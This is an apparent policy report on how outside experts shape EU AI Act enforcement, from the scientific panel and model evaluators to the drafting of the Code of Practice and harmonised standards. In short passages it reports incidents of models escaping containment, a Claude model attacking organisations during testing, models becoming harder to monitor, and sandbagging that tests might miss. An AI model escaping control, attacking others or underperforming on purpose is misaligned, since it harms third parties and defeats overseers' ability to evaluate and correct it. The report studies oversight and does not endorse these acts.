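The AI Office again has two weeks. It weighs the request against the company's interest in protecting trade secrets, and it can refuse. Here it does have to give the panel its reasons, and it regularly reports its decisions to the AI Board.

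Panel members may find it easier to get twenty votes than a rapporteur, because only the Commission's side can appoint a rapporteur. Members who start looking into a model on their own initiative may therefore have nobody entitled to make the request.

If the company hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, for a limited time and under security conditions. The AI Office can still withhold them if it foresees a leak. These restrictions make sense for trade secrets, but they fit badly with the voting rule for alerts. If the decisive evidence is in a company's confidential files, three members will have seen it, and at least 28 others will have to vote largely on trust.

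### What the panel has done so far

The panel first met shortly before 2 August 2026. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Commission Vice-President Virkkunen on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The agenda also covered AI systems that improve themselves and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

After that meeting, panel members contributed questions for the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The AI Office asked both companies for every case in which a model had escaped containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessments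 and safety practices.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel may have suggested this question, since monitoring had been on the agenda on 9 October, but the Commission hasn't said which questions came from panel members.

Both companies have replied. The Commission is assessing the answers and could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), who relays a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Stanciuc dates the requests to October. If that is right, the members' questions reached the companies within about three weeks of the special meeting.

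This is the panel's most visible influence on enforcement so far, and the panel seems to have used neither of its formal powers. The AI Office was preparing the requests anyway and took suggestions. Such informal help is quick, but it depends on the Office wanting it. The regulation also gives panel members access to a company's documents only through the formal procedure, so the experts who proposed the questions may have no right to read the replies.

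The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, explained where it wanted scientific input, and invited members to propose topics. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, CBRN risks and loss of control. The lots in the AI Office's €9 million tender cover nearly the same subjects, so panel members could become useful critics of the contractors' tests.

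The Commission's accounts of the panel's first six months mention no qualified alert. The panel is new and has met three times, so it is still unclear how it would behave if the AI Office didn't want to act.

### Experts who test models for the Commission

Article 92 allows outside experts to do more than advise. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, explains how the European Commission appoints them and what they can examine. It doesn't cover evaluators that companies hire, and the AI Office is developing separate requirements for them.

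The Commission can find these experts in three ways. It can publish a call for applications, keep a list of suitable people, and choose from that list without a new competition. It can directly appoint a member of the scientific panel. Or it can use a public procurement procedure, so a company or nonprofit that wins a tender could become an official evaluator.

When the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, it has to check whether the evaluation would affect that person's other work for the panel. For example, someone writing the panel's opinion on a model might have to hand over that task before testing the same model.

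The Commission may demand access to the model through a programming interface, and to its source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that host it. It may also demand to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access can include everything the provider's own employees get, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing.

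Access like this addresses a weakness in outside testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that its early tests of OpenAI's o3 might miss sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. METR also had little of the information it needed to interpret the results. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) uses this case to argue that access through a programming interface alone isn't enough.

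AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticized employee-level access as "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The criticism is reasonable because employees at one company may see far more than employees at another. The final regulation still allows employee-level access but requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

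The regulation may also ease the conflict between private tests and a company's right to defend itself. A company facing a fine can see the documents that the Commission cites against it, with confidential parts blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can normally see unredacted documents in the file but may not pass on what they read. The Commission could let such an expert check the test questions without revealing them to the people who train the company's next model. This access doesn't extend to the Commission's internal documents, so there may be disputes about whether a private test is one of them.

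### Checking that evaluators are independent

Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must consider whether the evaluator shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also looks at earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The draft said only "the 12 months", so the final wording gives the Commission more freedom to look further back.

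None of these ties automatically excludes an evaluator, because the Commission only has to take them into account. An evaluator that tested a model for OpenAI under a paid contract eight months ago could still be chosen. The Commission would have to judge whether the contract matters, and it will often be tempted to decide against that because so few qualified evaluators are available.

The company under evaluation can object that an expert lacks the required independence or competence, but an objection doesn't stop the work. The Commission may end the appointment if the company's evidence proves the objection "manifestly and unequivocally", if the expert's circumstances change in a way that raises serious doubt, or if the expert fails to keep information secure. The high standard of proof is sensible because a company that could easily remove evaluators could delay every test.

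According to Uuk, EU agencies in older fields have stricter conflict-of-interest rules. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and its limits also cover unpaid advisory roles and lectures at company events. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare investments, jobs, consultancy, research funding and other interests over five years. Both agencies publish these declarations. The scientific panel's declaration form resembles the food agency's, but the draft rules for evaluators required no declaration.

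The Future of Life Institute made five requests about independence, and the final text met some of them in part.

| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| No current ties to any provider, including research funding, advisory roles and close relatives' interests | Partly met. Experts must remain independent, but the criteria don't name funding or advisory roles |
| No limits based on past industry ties until August 2028, then automatic exclusion for any conflict in the previous 12 months | Not met. The Commission weighs past ties case by case from the start |
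| Compulsory public declarations covering three years and close relatives | Partly met. Declarations are compulsory and cover relatives, but there is no duty to publish them |
| No job or other tie with a provider for 12 months after the appointment | Not met |
| Compulsory removal of a compromised expert, who must also report the problem and withdraw | Partly met. The Commission may remove the expert but doesn't have to |

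The institute's position is more lenient than its comparison with medicines suggests. It wanted to let people move straight from AI companies into evaluation for the first two years, because there might otherwise be too few qualified candidates. This seems right, because drug regulators can choose from many doctors and university scientists who have never worked for the drug's manufacturer, while much of the experience of testing frontier models comes from working for AI companies or under contract with them. A three-year ban could exclude some of the best evaluators.

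The Commission would lose much less expertise by publishing declarations, so leaving this out is harder to defend. Panel members who carry out evaluations will have public declarations anyway, because the panel's rules require them. But journalists and rival companies may have no way to check what the Commission knew about the past contracts of an evaluator from outside the panel.

### Joining the company afterwards

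The final regulation does not ban experts from working for a provider after evaluating its model. An expert could deliver a favourable report on a company's model in March and start a job there in April. They would still have to keep what they learned confidential, but the Commission would have little chance of proving that the prospect of the job had softened the report.

A ban would make experts harder to recruit, because few evaluators would accept a two-week assignment that barred them from working anywhere in the industry for the next 12 months. A narrower ban, covering only the company whose model the expert had tested, would remove the most direct temptation and let the expert work for other companies. The Commission could also pay experts for the waiting period, as some private employers do.

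The Commission did include a rule about later employment in the same regulation, but it applies to technical experts whom companies hire to read the Commission's confidential file, not to experts who test a company's model for the Commission. An expert hired by a company must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor, up to three years after the investigation ends.

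## Outside experts as drafters of codes, laws and official reports

Outside experts also wrote some of the rules that the panel members and contractors described so far work under. The main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how providers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office organised the work, and 13 independent experts wrote the text between autumn 2024 and July 2025.

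### Why the Act called for a code

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the negotiations and left the duties for it vague. They provided for a code because formal standards would have taken too long to fill the gaps, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). They also had a reason to keep the details out of the Act itself. The think tank interface points out that very specific rules can be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. For example, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them but doesn't settle which tests are good enough or how much of the testing outsiders should do.

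The code may serve only until harmonised standards replace it. The law firm Slaughter and May explained that the Commission could have imposed "common rules" if the drafters had missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 or the AI Office had found their text inadequate. The Commission's small staff would then have had to write the technical rules for which it had sought outside help.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

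The AI Office opened the process to interested organisations and experts in July 2024. It chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had come forward, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests in the field, and for gender and geographic balance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names all 13 chairs and vice-chairs.

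| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance of risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

The drafters included computer scientists, law professors and a former member of the European Parliament (Schaake). Some of them, or their employers, have since worked for the AI Office in other ways. Bengio sits on the scientific panel, and Anderljung came from GovAI, which is now a subcontractor on the CBRN evaluations.

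Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Each round then followed roughly the same pattern. The chairs published a draft, participants commented through an online survey and in working-group meetings, and the chairs revised the text. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the code.

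The drafters had a very tight schedule. The first draft came out on 14 November, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and the survey form, *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), set a deadline of 28 November for replies. The drafters received 354 submissions and published the next version three weeks after that deadline, so they had to get through about 17 submissions a day. They admitted in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they might have left some parts unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. Participants could comment on that draft until 15 January, a period that included Christmas.

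A third draft followed on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The drafters missed the Act's target date of 2 May and delivered the final text on 10 July. By then the AI Office had counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses, according to its closing message in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office also paid contractors to support the drafting. Technopolis Group was one, but it gives no details of its tasks. Public accounts of the support contract name three others: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that people who dealt with these three told campaigners that they prepared meetings, handled communications and reviewed or summarised written comments. Most of this was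 administration, but people who summarise hundreds of comments influence which ones the drafters notice.

### How the rule on external evaluation changed

One of the most disputed questions was whether a company must let outsiders test a model before releasing it. The drafters changed their answer in each version.

| Version | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Companies ensure "sufficient" independent testing | Companies enable independent testing "as appropriate" |
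| Second draft, December 2024 | Outside assessment only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Companies give outside testers access and legal protection |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside assessment unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Companies facilitate exploratory outside assessments |
| Final code, July 2025 | Outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or no qualified evaluator can be found | Companies give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access |

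The first version already went further than the Act, which, as the technology news site The Decoder noted, didn't provide for compulsory outside testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's introductory text that guides interpretation, lets companies test internally or externally. The drafters were unsure of their proposal and asked participants when outside testing would be unnecessary and who would count as a suitable evaluator.

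According to the second draft, companies said there were few mature evaluators and feared that compulsory testing would turn into an approval system, in which no model could be released without an outsider's consent. Other participants wanted strict, mandatory testing. The drafters required outside assessors only if a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself. A company whose new model was unusually good at hacking would therefore have needed outside help, while one releasing a close copy of an existing model might not have.

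The drafters made other concessions. The company had to include the outside assessment in its report to the AI Office only when it released the model, and it could reject the assessors' recommendations if it recorded the disagreement. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own tests. In return, the drafters defined a qualified assessor as someone with subject knowledge, technical skill, good information security and enough independence from the company.

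The third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice made outside assessment the default. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed this because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves, but it found the draft's safeguards as a whole "considerably diluted" since the first version. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional again. Under its proposal, the code would only encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed additional risk, the company lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. A leading AI company, with hundreds of safety researchers, would rarely have lacked expertise.

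The drafters didn't accept that proposal. The final *Code of Practice* (2025) still requires a company to use independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions. The first covers models at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. The second applies if the company has searched early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator, in which case it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could become important because evaluators are in short supply.

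The companies' complaints about access after release had a similarly mixed result. An earlier industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing budgets and engineering support. In the final version, companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish. But they must give evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model, including those with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Evaluators can normally publish their findings within 30 business days, or about six weeks, while the second draft had suggested 60 days' notice.

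The drafters weakened the rule in December because of the companies' objections, then strengthened it again in March. Industry did not steadily weaken this provision, though other parts of the code fit that pattern better.

### Who signed and what the code does in law

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In a post quoted by Mondaq, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

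A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters wrote that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. This makes the code legally weaker than a harmonised standard, although the law firm's article on Mondaq describes the code's effect as a presumption of compliance.

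The main benefit of signing the code is a more predictable relationship with the regulator. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That grace period is over, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission. The Commission can fine a signatory for breaking the Act, but not merely for departing from the code.

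The AI Office and the AI Board had to judge whether the experts' text was adequate, and both approved it. They could have rejected it, but the final version arrived only 23 days before the rules took effect, so rejection would have left companies with new legal duties and no detailed guidance.

The code has been approved, but whether it matches the law is still unsettled. The Act requires companies to keep information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allegedly contains exemptions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* records that the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened the inquiry in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained. If the complaint is right, 13 unelected drafters narrowed a duty that elected legislators had imposed, and the officials who checked their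 work approved it.

### The dispute over influence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, objected most strongly to the workshops for AI companies. By their account, 15 US companies made up nearly half of the invitation list, and about 350 other organisations, including rights groups, universities and smaller businesses, couldn't attend. In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office usually took the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Campaigners had long asked for a workshop of their own but got one only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

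*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied giving technology companies more access than others. The Commission's own description of the process doesn't fully support the denial, since it includes dedicated workshops for the companies in addition to the general meetings. The Commission justified the workshops by calling model providers the code's "main addressees". That is a sensible reason to consult providers, who know what a safety measure costs and whether it would work, but it doesn't justify keeping the minutes from everyone else. Sources told the campaigners that the minutes were withheld despite a promise to share them.

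Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", and Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also pressed the Commission to change course, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. On the day the final code was published, the industry association CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the code still imposed "a disproportionate burden" on providers.

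Writers and publishers had practical as well as legal complaints. The European Writers' Council called the procedure rushed. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, never received the full list of participants she had asked for, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. The second draft required companies to check whether data they bought or obtained from others infringed copyright, but the third required only reasonable efforts to get adequate information about this.

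Companies' better access doesn't prove that they determined the text, but the treatment of discrimination suggests they influenced it. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to take large-scale, illegal discrimination off the compulsory list of systemic risks, and the drafters removed it in the third draft. The drafters may have had a legal reason, because the Act ties systemic risk to the special abilities of the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. They kept harmful manipulation on the list, although the industry paper on the third draft had asked for it to become optional. The AI Office later set aside €1.2 million to test for it.

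Companies also had influence outside meetings because they could refuse to sign the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters had to give them "enough to get them to sign". Campaigners had much less to bargain with. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

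The two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudswoman about the consultants. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. It would help to know whether the contractors declared these ties and what the Commission decided, because there is no sign in the published accounts that anyone checked the contractors' summaries against the original comments.

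The public can follow the early rounds fairly well, because the three drafts are available and the drafters explained many of their changes in the second. There is no comparable record for the last three months. No public draft appeared between March and July, so outsiders can't tell which of the last changes came from written comments and which from late conversations. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote at the end of June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process.

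### Interpreting the code after publication

Experts can also shape a rule after its drafters have finished, by explaining what it means. In October 2026 the Commission published a report on Commitment 8 of the code, which requires companies to assign four responsibilities for managing systemic risk: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. Companies must give the people assigned to each responsibility enough money, staff, information and computing power.

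According to its abstract, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording, context and purpose of the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The abstract reads like an academic study's and includes a "research question" about how to interpret the text, but the catalogue lists only a Commission department, DG CNECT, as the author.

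The missing names matter to a company lawyer because a checklist written by officials probably reflects how the AI Office will read a company's documents, while the AI Office may disagree with parts of one written by outside researchers. Readers would also want to know whom else those researchers advise. Courts can overrule either group on what the Act requires, but most companies will follow a checklist with the Commission's name on it long before a court rules.

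### California's working group

In California, outside experts wrote recommendations but did not draft the law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and sought advice on what to do instead from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, both vice-chairs of the EU code, helped write the report.

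The group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outside researchers get legal protection when they test models. It didn't support or oppose any particular bill, but state senator Scott Wiener revised his bill, SB 53, with the recommendations in mind, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects their employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

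SB 53 is weaker on outside evaluation than the EU code. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Companies now have to describe how they use outside evaluators, and they do not have to hire any. The working group had no power to prevent this. However, the bill's successive versions and the legislature's votes are public, so anyone can see where legislators departed from the experts' advice. Responsibility is therefore divided more clearly than in the EU, where the experts' own text became the official code.

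### Paying for the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments use it to decide which risks to take seriously, though it isn't binding. The UK institute hosts its secretariat, and a British minister appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it. DSIT gave Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract to recruit, employ and pay the writers, designers and proofreaders for the 2026 edition.

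DSIT awarded the contract without competition. It argued in its notice, *International Resource* (2025), that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair and that only a contract with his own organisation could create that direct link. The argument is a little circular, because the ministry chose the chair and then treated that choice as a reason nobody else could supply the staff. DSIT did assess conflicts of interest before the award, and answering to a chair from one institute and an employer from another would have been awkward for the writers. Still, nobody tested whether another organisation could have done the work for less.

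Bengio decided the report's final scope, chose the writers and senior advisers, managed the drafting and reviewed the text. The notice gives the ministry no comparable role in the content. The ministry's main control was his appointment, which it had extended for only 12 months. An Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by governments and international bodies, could comment on the draft.

The contract ran until the end of March 2026, shortly after the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out. The report neutrally describes the EU code as a voluntary framework that helps companies comply with the Act. Bengio oversaw this official review of a field in which he had also helped write the rules. A government that reads both documents may take them for independent sources of advice, although he led work on each.

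## Technical standards written by committees

Harmonised standards are technical standards that private committees write at the European Commission's request. They may eventually replace the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The standards now being prepared under the AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The Act requires providers to have a risk management system and to make their AI systems appropriately accurate, but it leaves the details to the committees.

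Harmonised standards are voluntary. If a company follows one, and the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal (the EU's legal gazette), the law presumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough, so most companies will probably follow the standards.

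### From a phrase in the law to a test

The Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They can refuse a request, but they accepted a first one on AI in 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request once the Act was law. The new request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

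The Commission's request already defines some terms, including accuracy, which it describes as a system's ability to perform its intended task. It tells the drafters not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. If one medical scan in 100 shows a tumour, a system that always answers "no tumour" is right 99% of the time but useless to a doctor. A standard could require the provider to measure how many tumours the system misses on scans from the kind of hospital that will buy it. An inspector could then repeat the measurement.

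CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had founded in June 2021. Its experts write drafts in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations take the formal decisions, and each follows the position agreed by its country's "mirror committee". When a draft is ready, it enters a stage called the enquiry, in which anyone can comment through the national bodies. The delegations then normally vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.

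The European Commission reviews the published standard before giving it legal effect. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it would use its own staff for the review. Their checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. For some earlier standards, the Commission had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has several people on JTC 21. If a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament and member states can still object later, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

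Commission officials also follow the drafting. Seven have registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit, but they have no vote and don't write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fit together. The Commission concluded that it has the expertise for the final reviews. It may still be short of time if several standards arrive at once in 2027.

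### How the quality management standard got through

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and documenting a product and for handling problems after it goes on sale. Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, according to an expert quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

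The Commission judged the international standard unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation. Under that definition, a company could weigh the harm its hiring software does to rejected applicants against profit. The AI Act, by contrast, addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, until the experts agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and change the rest.

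The draft went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. A vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first published standard supporting the Act, just over three years after the Commission's first request.

Publication alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as in force since 14 October 2026, but it is unclear whether this date refers to a citation in the Official Journal. A company should check the Journal before relying on the standard.

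### What is finished and what is late

The Commission's second request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later, and JTC 21 missed it. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The count of published documents overstates the committee's progress. A newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) shows that most of the 11 documents published by June 2025 were international texts that the committee had adopted.

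| Subject | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Enquiry began in May |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Enquiry began in May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry began in May; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets, conformity assessment | Still in development in July |

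To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This disadvantages small organisations, because the enquiry is often their first chance to see a draft, and their comments would come too late for the version companies use first. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the quality management standard apparently went to a vote anyway.

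EU legislators postponed the Act's own deadlines, citing the late standards as one reason. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In June, Parliament and the Council approved changes that give providers of standalone systems, such as hiring software, until 2 December 2027, and providers of AI built into regulated products until August 2028 (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained that the EU had only given itself more time (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

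If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 as planned, the Commission will have only six months to review and cite it, and companies will have to adapt in the same period. The Commission's request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027, so it will presumably need an extension. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

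### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. The Commission doesn't know the members' employers either. The online platform its officials use shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others identified as members in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people in all.

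| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four each for Microsoft and IBM. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the sample is incomplete. Consultants also have more reason than civil servants to report their membership online, because advertising a committee seat on LinkedIn can win them clients. The true share of companies and consultancies may therefore be somewhat below 55%, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership.

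The few national committees that publish their membership lists show a similar pattern, and those lists don't depend on LinkedIn. In France, industry makes up more than half of the committee, academics and researchers 18% and civil society 4%. Only two of the 89 British members come from civil society, and 30 of the 52 Dutch members come from industry.

JTC 21 began its own survey in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the survey found instead that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey began, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". The survey results are on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many members answered.

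The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had described themselves as independents, only 38% of the sample would count as industry. The industry share therefore depends heavily on whom the consultants work for, and they don't have to name their clients publicly.

Membership numbers are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries backed the same view and all turned out to have the same line manager. But smaller interests also hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, runs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

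### Why academics and nonprofits are few

An expert usually gets onto JTC 21 by joining a national standards body, paying its membership fee and asking for a place in the delegation. A multinational can do this in every country where it has an office, while a university researcher can do it in only one. The researcher also often has no employer willing to pay for months of drafting, which rarely leads to a publication. Experts normally cover their own travel and hotels. One nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents, and Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described following the work and collecting feedback as a full-time job.

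EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in setting standards on behalf of groups that industry might ignore, and the Commission funds them. Its average yearly grants are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. The grants must cover their work on all kinds of standards, not only those for AI. ETUC leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness and ANEC has experts in every working group, but none of the four can vote.

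Individual experts can apply to StandICT.eu, an EU-funded fellowship programme for people who work on digital standards. Its fellows include a convenor who worked on the quality management standard, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, so the money reaches people with influence. The fellowship pays for an expert's time but can't get them a place in a national delegation.

CEN and CENELEC replied to the criticism in an annex to the Commission's letter. They pointed out that the enquiry is open to everyone, and said they had gone beyond their usual practice with a public website, a LinkedIn group and an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work but don't show who proposed a clause or who pays that person.

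The campaigners wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning members with conflicts, but not against requiring disclosure, since a consultant could name their clients and stay on the committee.

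The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of finished standards is meaningful. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

### Free access to the finished text

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, so people have often had to pay to read rules with legal effect. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of some harmonised standards. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

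The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose a standard once the Official Journal has cited it, but says that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman noted in April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). A rejected job applicant should therefore be able to get the cited standard that the maker of the hiring software followed, but may never learn who argued for a lower requirement.

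### Do standards decide what is fair?

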